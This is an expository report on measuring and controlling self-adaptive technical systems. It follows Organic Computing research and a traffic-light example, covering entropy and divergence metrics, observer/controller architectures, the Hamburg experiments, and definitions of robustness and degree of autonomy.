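# Measuring self-adaptive systems at runtime to keep them under human control

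## Self-adaptive systems and the problem of controlling them

A self-adaptive system is a technical system that changes its own settings or behaviour while it runs, in response to its situation. Examples include cloud services that add servers when demand rises, and networks of cameras, robots and traffic lights. Many of these systems can also self-organise, which means that their parts can change which other parts they relate to or exchange messages with. Engineers build in these abilities because they cannot foresee every situation that a large networked system will meet. For the same reason, they cannot foresee everything the system will do, so the people responsible for it need a way to tell, while it runs, whether it still does what they want. One proposal is to keep computing numbers from the system's behaviour and show them to a human operator, but it is not obvious that this keeps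 the operator in control.

### Traffic lights that set their own green times

In a town with forty signalled intersections, an engineer would conventionally work out a timing plan from traffic counts, and the lights would repeat it until someone worked out a new one. A self-adaptive installation puts a small computer at each intersection, which counts arriving cars and sets the green times itself. Researchers have published on such networks, under the name "Organic Traffic Control", since at least 2008. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt* (Tomforde and Goller, 2020) used traffic control as the first of three test applications for a measure of adaptation.

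Self-adaptation is a system's change of its own settings or behaviour at runtime in response to its situation. For example, when the queue on a north–south road grows at 7:45, an intersection might lengthen its north–south green from 30 to 45 seconds. Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, prefer the term self-configuration, which they define as a change of parameters. They reserve self-organisation for a change of structure, meaning the components and the links between them. For example, three intersections along a main road might start exchanging messages and shift their greens so that cars pass all three without stopping, a "green wave". In the evening they end this arrangement, and the middle intersection starts coordinating with a neighbour on the cross street. This is self-organisation because the links between intersections change, even though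 green times may change too.

*A Measurement Framework for the Assessment of Self-Adaptation and Self-Organisation in Systems* (Goller, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Kiel, uses a different definition, under which any set of entities is self-organising if it achieves a global behaviour through local interactions and without central control. A network of intersections could meet this definition even if its links never changed, but a network with a central control unit could not, even if its links changed every hour. Goller notes that some systems from Organic Computing, the research programme behind much of this work, don't meet the definition, although the programme's researchers describe them as self-organising. The structural definition is more useful for measurement because an outsider can observe links appearing and disappearing.

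A third term is emergence, which Goller and Tomforde describe in *A Quantification Approach for Transferability in Lifelike Computing Systems* (2023) as large-scale behaviour that arises from small-scale interactions. A green wave across the whole town would be emergent if each intersection had negotiated only with its neighbours. Emergence can also be unwelcome. For example, one intersection might lengthen its main-road green and so release a bigger column of cars towards the next, which lengthens its own green to cope. Queues then build up on the side streets until both intersections swing back the other way, and the cycle starts again, even though each step is a sensible local response. In *On the stability of (self-)adaptive behaviour in continuously changing environments* (2021), Goller and Tomforde warn that the whole system can become unstable and even oscillate in this way, which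 can make the adaptation of its individual parts inappropriate. Researchers disagree about how to measure emergence and have made several rival proposals.

### The system model

Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, defines self-adaptive systems using two principles from the software engineer Danny Weyns. Viewed from outside, such a system reaches its goals despite change and uncertainty, with little or no human intervention. Internally, it has one part that does the work users care about and a feedback loop that monitors and adapts that part.

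Goller's model adopts the inside view and makes it precise enough to compute with. A system *S* is a collection of autonomous subsystems *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on (called "agents" in some of the literature), each with its own sensors and actuators. In the town, each intersection is a subsystem. Every subsystem contains a *productive system*, which does the actual work (here, switching the lamps), and a *control mechanism*, which monitors the productive system, changes its settings and determines relations to other subsystems. Goller treats the control mechanism as a single component and leaves its internal workings open. Designs from Organic Computing instead divide it into an observer, which condenses the incoming data into a description of the situation, and a controller, which chooses the changes. Organic Computing calls the productive system the "system under observation and control", and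 software engineers call it the "managed system".

A subsystem's *configuration* is the list of numerical settings that the control mechanism can change, written as a vector *c*ᵢ. For one intersection it might be (42, 38, 90, 12), meaning 42 seconds of green north–south, 38 seconds east–west, a full cycle of 90 seconds, and a start 12 seconds after the neighbouring light. The joint configuration of *S* combines the configurations of all subsystems, so forty intersections with four settings each give 160 numbers at every time step.

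The methods depend mainly on two assumptions, that every subsystem lets outsiders read its configuration and that the configuration changes only through the control mechanism, as the result of adaptation. If both hold, an outsider can study how the system adapts without access to the reasoning behind it. Goller and Tomforde concede that needing an explicit local configuration limits where anyone can use their methods. An intersection with four settings fits the model easily, but the model's configuration vector leaves out partnerships between intersections, so an observer who wants to follow self-organisation needs to read the messages as well.

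The last element of the model is the *operator*, the human who supplies the goals. These are expressed as a utility function *U*, which scores how desirable a state of the system is; for the town, it could be the negative of the average waiting time. In Goller's description, the user provides *U* and then takes no further action to influence decisions, while Goller and Tomforde write that the user "usually" takes none. Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes a human in the loop, who carries out part of the adaptation, from a human on the loop, who watches and acts only when needed. The operator who matters for questions of control is on the loop. The model lets this person state goals and read configurations, but includes no separate channel for stepping in.

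### Where the field came from

Feedback is an old subject in engineering, and cybernetics had already taken up self-organisation in the 1940s. The present field began in 2001, when IBM published an article that described growing software complexity as a coming obstacle to further progress, because even the most skilled administrators could no longer keep up with maintenance. Two years later, the IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess proposed autonomic computing as a remedy, intended for data centres and modelled on the autonomic nervous system. An administrator would set high-level policies, and the machines would configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves.

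Organic Computing started shortly afterwards in Germany. According to Tomforde and colleagues, the name comes from a workshop on future topics in computer engineering in November 2002, although a separate group around Christoph von der Malsburg had already used it for a more biological programme. Goller dates the initiative to 2003. The German Research Foundation funded a priority programme on it from 2005 to 2011. "Organic" refers to lifelike properties such as flexibility and resilience, not to living tissue. The programme extended beyond data centres to large collections of devices that serve people directly, such as traffic lights.

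Tomforde and colleagues summarise the approach as "Move design-time decisions into runtime!" They stress two points that are often misread: self-organisation is a means, not a goal, and an organic system need not outperform a conventional one under normal conditions. Its advantage should be faster recovery after a *disturbance*, an event inside or outside the system that can push it out of acceptable behaviour.

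Industry has also adopted its own feedback loops. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 184 practitioners in 21 countries, gives automated server management and cloud services that adjust their computing resources as typical examples. It describes the classic response to complexity as transferring control from humans to software.

### Relief for the operator, and its price

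Goller and Tomforde argue that this transfer makes control both easier and harder. More autonomy makes a system easier for its administrator to control because the system handles its own adaptation, but it also adds complexity because somebody has to develop, monitor and control the autonomous capabilities. They see controllability "severely compromised" as systems become more interconnected and have to deal with unknown partners.

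In the town the relief is easy to picture. No operator could retime 160 settings every few minutes, and stating one goal takes a moment. The price appears when somebody asks why a particular light has been red for so long. Under a fixed timing plan the operator looks up the answer. Under self-adaptation the answer depends on the cars counted in the last few minutes, on messages from neighbouring intersections and, in most organic systems, on rules that the control mechanism has learned since its installation. None of this stands in a design document. If the network is an *open system*, which subsystems can enter and leave while it runs, the operator may not even have a current list of who is taking part. (A closed system has a fixed membership.)

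Goller gives the example of a commuter who knows that a certain light stays red for about 20 seconds. Today it has been red for over a minute, the street is empty, and the commuter considers driving on. The light is holding traffic back for an ambulance after an accident three blocks ahead, but from inside the car, a light that is working unusually well looks the same as a broken one. An operator who sees only that a green time has jumped is in much the same position.

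Tomforde and colleagues write that the user must always keep ultimate control while staying out of the detailed decisions. They ask for "controlled self-organisation", a requirement they call somewhat contradictory. They reject both full autonomy and zero autonomy, which leaves open how much autonomy a given system should have.

### Controllability in control theory and here

Engineers will associate the word controllability with control theory, where it has an exact and narrower meaning. A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the first to the second in finite time. A linear system *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*), with *n* state variables in *x* and inputs *u*, is controllable exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*. A related property is observability, which means that one can work out the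 system's starting state from its inputs and outputs over a finite period. Both are properties of the equations and don't refer to a person or to what that person understands.

Here controllability means the operator's ability to notice unwanted behaviour, understand it and bring the system back to acceptable behaviour in time. Passing the rank test is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A road network might pass the test, but its operator could still be unable to control it because they learn of a problem forty minutes late or cannot tell which input would help. Another network might fail because no input can reach many of its states, yet the operator might have all the control that matters through one switch that returns every light to a safe fixed plan.

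### Four conditions

Metrics are rules that turn observed behaviour into a number at each time step. This report examines the claim that they can keep a self-adaptive system under human control, which is true only if four conditions hold together. The list of conditions and its order are this report's own and do not come from any of the works cited.

1. What matters shows in quantities the observer can read.
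2. A metric separates abnormal from normal adaptation.
3. A human can find out in time what a signal means.
4. The human has a lever that works.

Each can fail while the others hold. For example, a traffic detector might get stuck and report an empty road for hours. Nothing then triggers the intersection to adapt, so its configuration stays the same while the queue grows. Goller's thesis starts from the hypothesis that unusual self-adaptation causes unexpected changes in behaviour, but here the problem is a lack of adaptation. An observer who monitors only configurations would miss it, while one who also monitors queue lengths would notice it.

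Self-adaptive systems are designed to change, which makes it hard to tell abnormal changes from normal ones. Goller's core assumption is that configuration changes stay small in normal operation, so large changes across many subsystems suggest something out of the ordinary. The morning rush hour may violate this assumption by causing large changes across the town every weekday when nothing is wrong.

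Like the commuter, the operator has to understand a signal in time. If forty intersections change their settings within five minutes, the operator needs to know whether the cause is an accident, a football match or a faulty software update before the congestion has spread. The operator in the system model can intervene only by restating the goal, and changing "minimise waiting time" to something else is a slow and imprecise way to stop two intersections from swinging back and forth.

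The published work covers these conditions unevenly. Goller mainly asks how to detect noteworthy self-adaptation events across a whole system, at runtime and without deep knowledge of it. Answering this requires readable quantities and a way to tell normal from abnormal. The thesis also provides a method for tracing a signal back to the subsystems most likely to have caused it, which helps with understanding. Detection is meant to let the user decide whether to intervene, but what the user can then do is a separate question.

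### Sliding windows, entropy and divergence

Most of the metrics rest on three statistical tools.

A *sliding time window* is the set of the most recent readings, such as those from the last ten minutes. Each new reading replaces the oldest. An observer can learn little from a single reading about whether an intersection is behaving unusually, but a window shows which settings it has been using and how often. A longer window is slower to reflect a change. With one reading a minute and a ten-minute window, for example, readings taken since a sudden change at 8:00 make up only half of the window at 8:05. A shorter window reacts faster but also fluctuates more with chance variations in traffic.

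Many metrics compare the current window with an earlier one. Goller prefers a recent earlier window to a fixed sample of "normal" operation, because what is normal shifts as the environment and the system change. This is reasonable, but it can hide a lasting change. For example, suppose the earlier window ends thirty minutes before the present, and the lights switch to a new, lasting pattern at 8:00. From 8:40 onwards, both windows lie entirely after the switch, and the difference between them fades even if the new pattern is bad. An operator who returns from a break at 8:45 has to check the metric's history, because its current value will look fine.

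*Entropy*, in Claude Shannon's sense, measures how evenly readings spread over the possible values. If a share *p*ᵢ of the readings falls on value *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

in bits. (Some authors take the natural logarithm, which multiplies every result by about 0.69.) Four lights are enough to see how it behaves:

| Green times of the four lights (seconds) | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
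| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 30, 30, 30, 60 | ¾, ¼ | 0.81 bits |
| 30, 30, 60, 60 | ½, ½ | 1 bit |
| 20, 30, 45, 60 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 2 bits |

Entropy depends only on the share of lights at each setting. If the lights in the third row all moved to 20, 20, 90 and 90 seconds, drivers would notice, but the entropy would still be 1 bit. A low value also doesn't show whether the lights are working well, because four identical green times may reflect good coordination or four lights that have returned to the same default after a fault. For settings that vary continuously, the observer has to sort readings into bins before counting them. Goller points out that too few bins hide information, and the right number differs from system to system.

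*Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares two distributions, typically those of two windows, and so does register a move from 30 and 60 seconds to 20 and 90. For distributions *p* and *q* over the same values it is

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ).

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that in the earlier window the lights spent half their time on a short green and half on a long one, so *p* = (0.5, 0.5), and that in the current window they spend nine tenths on the short green, so *q* = (0.9, 0.1). Then

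KL(*p*, *q*) = 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits,

KL(*q*, *p*) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits.

The results differ because the formula weights each value by its share in the distribution named first. When *p* comes first, half the weight falls on the long green, which has become rare in *q*. Divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who reports it has to say which window came first. Goller avoids the issue by averaging the two directions, which gives about 0.63 bits here.

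If the current window contains a setting that never occurred in the earlier one, the divergence from current to earlier is infinite. Analysts therefore smooth the distributions first, and the amount of smoothing affects the result. Pooling also loses information. When two intersections swap configurations, the pooled readings stay the same and the divergence is zero, a possibility that Tomforde and Goller mention and accept. Goller's later method would detect the swap because it compares each subsystem with its own past.

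The values are less precise than their unit suggests. Tomforde and Goller stress that they depend heavily on the number, type and resolution of the configuration's settings, and on how often the system adapts. Within one application, a higher value indicates a stronger change, but they rule out statements such as "twice as strong" and leave open how to convert the number into a level of adaptation. An operator who reads 0.74 needs experience with that particular network to judge whether the value is a concern.

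## Separating the observer and controller from the working system

Goller's model treats everything that adapts an intersection as a single component, the control mechanism. That is enough for computing metrics from outside, but an operator who may have to step in also needs to know what this component contains and what the lamps do when it stops. Richter, Mnif and colleagues (2006) proposed a general design for it in *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing*. They wanted to leave the parts of a system free to organise themselves and still be able to react to the resulting global behaviour, which is "sometimes completely unexpected". Richter (2009) describes the components at length in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, and Prothmann (2011) applies the design to traffic lights in *Organic Traffic Control*.

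A single change in traffic can show what each component does. Suppose a football match ends near one of the town's intersections at nine in the evening, and the flow on the lane from the stadium rises from 200 to 700 vehicles an hour within ten minutes. Timetabled signal plans handle such events badly. Prothmann gives an example from an arterial road in Karlsruhe, where traffic fell drastically on the afternoon of Sunday 27 June 2010 while Germany was playing England in the World Cup in South Africa.

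### How the observer describes the situation

The observer's first component, the *monitor*, samples chosen attributes of the productive system at a set rate. At the intersection, these are mainly vehicle counts from detectors in the road. The observer keeps all readings in a *log file* so that later steps can use the history as well as the latest value. A *preprocessor* then smooths the counts and derives quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as the length of the queue on the stadium road, which it can calculate from the counts at two detectors.

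The *data analyser* condenses these data into a few indicators of the system's current state. The indicators depend on the application. Richter suggests clustering algorithms and an entropy-based measure of emergence, while Prothmann suggests estimating delays and stops with a traffic model.

Alongside it, a *predictor* estimates what will happen next, so the controller can act before the queue builds up. Richter notes that any forecasting method should beat two very simple ones, one that assumes the last value will repeat and one that assumes the last change will repeat. If the stadium road carried 200 vehicles an hour and then 350, the first method predicts 350 and the second 500. An *aggregator* filters the results and passes them to the controller as a short list of numbers, the *situation parameters*.

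The controller can also change what the observer watches through the *model of observation*, which determines the attributes the monitor samples, how often it samples them, and which methods of analysis and prediction the observer applies. Richter includes this because a large system has too few sensors, too little bandwidth and too little computing power to observe all of it in detail. After the match, the controller might set more frequent counts for the stadium road and less frequent ones for a quiet side street.

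Letting the controller choose what the observer measures is sensible for control but makes oversight harder. An operator who relies on the same observer gets only the data the controller needed, and the log omits whatever the observer did not sample. In a traffic system, for example, if an unmonitored side street fills up with drivers avoiding the main road, the operator may learn of it late. Anyone who computes metrics for a human should therefore have some measurements that the controller cannot switch off.

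### How the controller chooses and learns

The controller keeps a table of rules. Each rule pairs a situation *C*ᵢ with an action *A*ᵢ and has a fitness value *F*ᵢ, which records how well the rule has done so far. Three loops use this table.

The fastest loop looks up the rules that match the current situation and applies the best-rated action, without any learning. A second loop waits for a fixed time Δ*t*, checks the new situation, and updates the applied rule's fitness. The delay gives the action time to take effect and keeps the controller from adding a second correction before it does. The third loop creates new rules when the table has no suitable one.

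Prothmann implemented the table with a *learning classifier system*, a machine learning method that builds up a set of if–then rules. The "if" part of a rule is a range of traffic flows, and the "then" part is a signal plan. Each rule also predicts the average delay per vehicle under its plan. After each use, the method moves the prediction *ρ* towards the delay *d* that the observer has estimated. Once a rule has had some use, the update is

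*ρ* ← *ρ* + 0.2 (*d* − *ρ*),

so a predicted delay of 25 seconds and an observed one of 35 give a new prediction of 27. Fitness here depends on how accurate the prediction is, and Prothmann counted errors below two seconds as accurate. A high fitness therefore doesn't mean that traffic flows well under the rule. It can also belong to a rule that reliably predicts a long wait.

On the evening of the match, the table has no rule for 700 vehicles an hour from the stadium. The third loop passes the measured flows to an *evolutionary algorithm*, which generates signal plans, scores them in a model of the intersection, keeps the best and varies them over many rounds. The lights follow an existing plan during the search. When the search ends, the best plan is added to the table with its predicted delay. The fast loop applies the plan, and two signal cycles later the controller compares the predicted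 delay with the delay estimated from the detectors. After the next match, the intersection can respond at once because the rule is already in the table.

Richter describes three kinds of action a controller can take. It can change a system's settings, change its structure, for instance which parts exchange information, or change the environment and leave the parts to react. Mnif, Richter and colleagues (2007), in *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms*, applied the architecture to robots whose collective behaviour had become undesirable. According to a later description by members of the same research group, the robots formed unwanted clusters, and the controller prevented this by altering their surroundings.

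In every case the controller measures success by the user's utility function, which Richter calls the *objective function*. It intervenes only for a reason, such as an indicator leaving its permitted range.

### Why untested rules stay in the simulator

*Incident-Aware Distributed Signal Systems in Self-Organised Traffic Control Systems* (Tomforde, Ohl and Thomsen, 2023) describes the traffic version of this design as a stack of layers. Layer 0 is the productive system, an ordinary traffic light controller. Layer 1 selects signal plans and learns from their results while traffic is flowing. When layer 1 has no suitable rule, layer 2 searches for new plans offline in a traffic simulator.

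Layers 1 and 2 are separate because learning by trial and error involves making mistakes. In one of Prothmann's recommended configurations, the evolutionary algorithm tries 24 new plans in each of 64 rounds, or 1,536 plans for a single traffic situation. If an intersection tested each plan on real drivers for only three minutes, the search would take more than three days. Many of the plans would be poor, and traffic from a football match would clear on the first evening, long before the search ended. Richter adds that a bad strategy in the real world can be very expensive and can even cause a system to fail permanently.

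Richter concedes that every model simplifies, so the best plan in the simulator may not be the best on the road. Layer 1 is meant to correct for this by updating its rules with measured results, but if the model differs too much from reality, somebody or something has to update the model. The simulator removes only the plans that perform badly in simulation, so a new plan still gets its first real trial on real drivers. In Richter's general design, the controller tests new rules in simulation only if a model is available. An operator who hears that a system has an observer and a controller should therefore ask whether it also has a simulator, and when anyone last compared the simulator with real traffic.

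Above these layers, the user's objective function determines what learning and simulation try to improve, and neighbouring intersections can coordinate green waves. Each intersection finds the strongest stream of traffic passing through it and sends a partnership request to the intersection that stream comes from. An intersection that receives several requests accepts one, and the rejected intersections try their second choice. The partners form a chain and pass messages along it and back to set a common cycle time, which is the longest that any member needs. They calculate their starting times from the travel times between them. If an intersection is notified that an accident has closed a road, it can count the traffic on that road as zero, so that the green wave forms elsewhere.

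### One observer or many

The architecture does not fix the number of observers and controllers. A town could have one pair for all forty intersections, one pair at each intersection, or a pair at each intersection with another above them. The table's entries on failure are inferences from the design, not experimental results.

| Arrangement | What the observers receive | What happens if a pair fails |
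|---|---|---|
| Central | Data from the whole town, usually condensed | All lights keep running, but none adapts |
| Distributed | Local counts and messages from neighbours | One intersection stops adapting, and its neighbours lose a partner |
| Hierarchical | Local detail below, summaries above | If the upper pair fails, intersections still adapt but lose town-wide guidance |

A central observer has the widest view, but it has to receive all the data and make all the decisions. Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer (2008), in *Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures*, point out that a central controller with limited computing power cannot direct every part of a growing system and has to deal with groups instead. They studied the problem in a simulation of two streams of cars crossing at right angles at an intersection without traffic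 lights. Without any observer or controller, cars from the two streams blocked each other in the middle, and some stayed stuck for the whole run.

In the distributed version, each car had its own observer, which tracked only the positions and delays of adjacent cars. The car's controller made it stop if an adjacent car was in its way and had waited longer. In the central version, one observer added up the delays of the cars waiting in each stream, and one controller held back or released a whole stream at a time.

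Richter reports a comparison of this kind between a central and a distributed version, with four levels of conflict between the participants. Although the central version had more information, it did better only at the lowest level, and the distributed version overtook it as conflict increased. This is evidence against the idea that one observer with all the data is always best. But if the central controller there also worked with whole streams, the distributed controllers could give much finer instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a wider view. Richter takes the result as an argument for a system that can switch between the two arrangements.

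Distributed control makes a system harder for its operator to monitor. When two neighbouring intersections cause each other's queues to grow and shrink in a cycle, each local observer records only that arrivals are rising and falling. The cycle becomes visible when somebody compares the two records. A town may therefore be right to distribute control and still need an observer above the intersections so that the operator can see such cycles.

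Hierarchical arrangements offer this, but they lose detail. Richter compares them to a company whose senior managers don't deal with low-level decisions. Goals become more general towards the top, and each level has fewer possible states to distinguish. Prothmann designed such a level for traffic, a "Regional Manager" that builds a graph of the road network and works out which streams the intersections should coordinate. However, an operator who reads only the summaries that reach the upper level will miss any problem they leave out.

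### Comparison with monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Autonomic computing has a similar design, usually called MAPE, for *monitor, analyse, plan, execute*. An "autonomic manager" reads sensors on a managed element such as a database, analyses the readings, plans a change if needed and carries it out. All four steps share a store of knowledge about the system and its policies. Managers can also supervise other managers. Richter names MAPE as a major inspiration. Monitoring and analysis correspond to the observer, and planning and execution correspond to the controller. The shared knowledge corresponds roughly to the log file, the rule table and the simulation model.

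According to Richter, Organic Computing differs in more than its field of application. It treats interaction with people as essential and puts more emphasis on learning at every level and on keeping self-organisation under control.

These are mostly differences of emphasis. The four steps allow an engineer to put a learning method or a simulator into the planning step, and a database could presumably go on answering queries after its manager had crashed. The organic design adds an explicit division between quick reactions from tested rules and a slow search for new ones. This helps operators, who can stop the search and keep the tested rules instead of switching off adaptation altogether.

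### Two intersections in Hamburg

Prothmann tested the design on computer models of two intersections in Hamburg: K7, which has three arms, and K3, which has four and carries more traffic. The baseline was each intersection's existing signal plans, which changed at fixed times of day. Both versions handled the traffic that a census recorded on a workday between 6 a.m. and 7 p.m., with vehicle arrival times varied at random. Each run covered three consecutive days. The organic controller began the first day with an empty rule table and kept what it learned for the following days. Prothmann repeated this ten times and compared the average delay per vehicle.

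At K7, the organic controller reduced the average delay by 13.7% on the first day, 14.3% on the second and 14.9% on the third. In these runs, layer 2 scored plans with a standard formula for delay at traffic lights. The controller did only slightly better than the existing plan during the morning peak, and its advantage disappeared for a while around noon, when the existing control switched plans. At K3, with the same formula, delays were shorter than under the existing plans for nearly the whole day, but slightly longer at the start of the morning peak.

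Most of the improvement at K7 came on the first day, so the method learns quickly, but it also keeps changing. Layer 2 ran about 85 searches on the first day, or one every nine minutes, and about 37 on each of the next two, even though the underlying traffic demand was ordinary. The searches continued partly because the table was full by early on the second day and new rules displaced old ones. In a separate test at K3 with the recommended settings, layer 1 changed the signal plan every six minutes on average. No operator could approve each of these changes, or even read them all, for forty intersections.

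Prothmann repeated the K7 experiment with a detailed traffic simulator in layer 2 instead of the formula, and delays fell slightly further. He thinks the most likely explanation is that this version ran more searches and had room for more rules. But he also mentions that the same simulator provided both the "real" traffic and the model in which the controller tested its plans. This limits what the experiment can show, because the main risk of testing rules in a simulator is that the simulator differs from the road, and here the two were unusually alike.

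The comparison has other limits. It used a timetable as the baseline, so the results do not show that the organic controller beats other adaptive systems, and cities already use several of those. Prothmann also assumed that both intersections had additional detectors. The test used an ordinary workday, although irregular events such as football matches were a main reason for building the system.

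Traffic lights can also adapt well without a separate observer and controller. Prothmann describes a system by Stefan Lämmer and colleagues in which approaching vehicles exert "pressure" on the lights, and each intersection serves the combination of movements with the highest priority. In a simulation of 13 intersections in Dresden, it reduced vehicle delays by 9% compared with the existing coordinated plans. The study assumed that the positions of all vehicles were known, and Prothmann thinks road users might find the constantly changing order of green phases hard to understand. The percentages from Hamburg and Dresden are not comparable, but together they suggest that the case for separate layers has to rest at least as much on control as on shorter delays.

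### What the separation secures

The clearest benefit is that the productive system can run without the layers above it. *Addressing Challenges Beyond Classic Control with Organic Computing* (Kantert, Tomforde and Müller-Schloer, 2015) illustrates this with a heating system. In a classic control loop, one controller compares the room temperature with the target and switches the heater. If that controller fails, nothing regulates the heater. In the organic version, the productive system contains a simple loop of this kind, and the upper layers only adjust it. If they fail, the heating still works, though less well.

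A traffic light that has a complete signal plan of its own can keep working if the upper layers crash, but the plan may not be a good one. If the crash happens just after a football match, the lights will still give the empty stadium road a long green at three in the morning. The protection also covers only upper layers that stop. If a controller keeps running but sends bad plans, the productive system will carry them out.

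The separation also gives engineers a fixed place to measure and intervene. The observer sends all descriptions of the situation to the controller, and the controller sends all changes of settings to the productive system. Engineers who record both can later reconstruct which situation led to which change. They can also stop adaptation by cutting the connection between the controller and the productive system, while the productive system keeps running. Both tasks would be harder in a system whose adaptation is scattered through its working code.

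Separating the observer from the productive system does not make its observations correct. In the design that Kantert and colleagues describe, both receive the same sensor data, so the observer cannot check that data independently. A stuck traffic detector therefore corrupts both the controller's decision and the feedback on it. If the detector reports an empty road, the controller plans for one, and it may rate that plan highly because the delay estimates come from the same detector.

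The controller is not safe by construction either. Kantert and colleagues write that organic systems have no specific control law and that "good behaviour cannot be proven". They rely on evidence that such systems work well in changing environments. At Prothmann's intersections, safety came from minimum phase durations and a fixed phase order, which the learning layers could not alter. These restrictions keep crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, but they would still let a controller give a side street only the minimum green time all evening while its queue grew back to the next intersection.

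## Acceptable behaviour, robustness and the degree of autonomy

Whether a growing queue on one side street counts as a failure depends on what the town has decided to accept. If its only goal is a short average delay at the intersection, a few dozen waiting cars on a minor road may barely change that average. *Adaptivity and Self-organisation in Organic Computing Systems* (Schmeck, Müller-Schloer and colleagues, 2010) proposed a framework that classifies systems as robust, adaptable or adaptive and quantifies how autonomously they work. Schmeck's 2008 talk, *Organic Computing*, had already given definitions and formulas for all of these.

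### Four regions of possible states

The *state* of a system is the list of current values of everything that describes it. For one intersection, Schmeck includes the street layout, detector readings, signal settings, learned rules, simulator data and the objectives themselves. The user supplies evaluation criteria that turn each state into one or more scores, such as delay and number of stops. The possible states then fall into four regions:

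- The *target space* contains the states that fully meet the user's goals.
- The *acceptance space* contains the states that pass a threshold set by the user.
- The *survival space* contains the states from which control actions can bring the system back into the acceptance space.
- The *dead zone* contains all remaining states, those with defects that no control action can repair.

Suppose the town wants an average delay of at most 30 seconds and tolerates up to 60. An intersection with a 25-second delay is in the target space, and one with a 50-second delay is still acceptable. An intersection with a 90-second delay is in the survival space if a new signal plan or an operator's instruction can bring the delay back below 60. If a lorry knocks over the signal mast, the intersection is in the dead zone, because no setting will turn the lamps on again.

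The user sets the limits of the acceptance space, but the survival space depends on which control actions are available. Gridlock in a town centre may be impossible to clear if the operator can only change the lights' green times, but possible if the operator can also hold cars back at the edge of town. Adding a control action can therefore make a system easier to control even if the system behaves as before.

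The thresholds also cover only the properties that someone thought to include. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt* argues that too much adaptation conflicts with stability and user acceptance. Traffic lights that change their plan every few minutes may irritate drivers, but if the town has set a threshold only for delay and the lights meet it, they remain in the acceptance space.

### Robust, adaptable and adaptive systems

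Schmeck treats a disturbance as a jump from one state to another and defines each property relative to a set *D* of disturbances. A system is *strongly robust* if no disturbance in *D* moves it out of the target space or out of the acceptance space. It is *weakly robust* if disturbances in *D* may move it out of the target space but never out of the acceptance space. It is *adaptable* if disturbances in *D* move it from an acceptable state no further than the survival space and external control can return it to an acceptable state. It is *adaptive* if it is adaptable and can return without external control.

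For example, rain might raise the delay at an intersection from 25 to 40 seconds, which is weakly robust behaviour. A football match might raise it to 90 seconds. If the operator then has to load a special plan, the intersection is adaptable with respect to football matches, and if its own controller finds a plan that brings the delay down to 55 seconds, it is adaptive.

"Adaptive" here describes an outcome and doesn't require any change of settings. A fixed timetable that keeps delays below 60 seconds in all weathers counts as adaptive with respect to rain, since it never leaves the acceptance space and so never has to return to it. Schmeck also separates robustness from *flexibility*, which concerns changing objectives. If the council decides that buses should have priority, the traffic stays the same but the acceptance space changes, and the lights may now be outside it. Flexibility matters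 to an operator who steers the system mainly by changing its goals.

The definitions have two gaps. They set no deadline for recovery, so a system that recovers in six hours counts as just as adaptive as one that recovers in six minutes, even though six hours may be too late to be useful. They also cover only disturbances that occur while the system is in an acceptable state. If a second accident happens while the town is still recovering from the first, the definitions don't guarantee that it will recover, even if it is adaptive to each accident alone.

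### The degree of autonomy

The measure of autonomy compares how much there is to set inside the system with how much somebody can set from outside. Let *V*ᵢ be the logarithm of the number of possible configurations of the working system, and *V*ₑ the logarithm of the number of configurations open to the user once the system has a control mechanism. With logarithms to base 2, both are in bits. Schmeck calls the difference *V*ᵢ − *V*ₑ the complexity reduction and defines the static degree of autonomy as

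α = (*V*ᵢ − *V*ₑ) / *V*ᵢ.

An intersection with four settings, each with 32 possible values, has 32⁴ = 2²⁰ configurations, or about a million, so *V*ᵢ is 20 bits. If the operator steers it by choosing one of 32 goals, *V*ₑ is 5 bits and α = (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75.

An α of 0 means that the operator has to specify as much information as the system's internal configuration contains. At 1, which Schmeck calls full autonomy, the operator can specify nothing. A negative value means that the automation has given the operator more to specify. For example, α is −0.5 if the control mechanism comes with 30 bits of learning parameters that the operator has to set.

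The static degree counts what could be set. A dynamic degree, β, counts what the operator and the control mechanism actually do over a period of time. If *v*ᵢ(*t*) is the number of bits in the internal control actions at time *t*, and *v*ₑ(*t*) the number of bits in the external ones, then

β = ∫(*v*ᵢ(*t*) − *v*ₑ(*t*)) d*t* / ∫*v*ᵢ(*t*) d*t*.

In one of Prothmann's tests in Hamburg, the controller changed the signal plan every six minutes on average. If each change sets all 20 bits, the controller sets 200 bits an hour. An operator who sends two 5-bit goals in the same hour contributes 10 bits, so β = (200 − 10)/200 = 0.95.

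Schmeck defines a self-organising system as allowing for *controlled self-organisation* if its static degree of self-organisation is small and its dynamic degree is high. However, the talk expresses the degree of self-organisation as a ratio *k* : *m*, for *k* control mechanisms among *m* subsystems, and this ratio has no static and dynamic forms. Only the degree of autonomy has them, and Schmeck and colleagues state that it provides the basis for controlled self-organisation. The sensible reading is therefore a low static degree of autonomy α and a high dynamic degree β, which means that the operator could set a great deal but seldom does.

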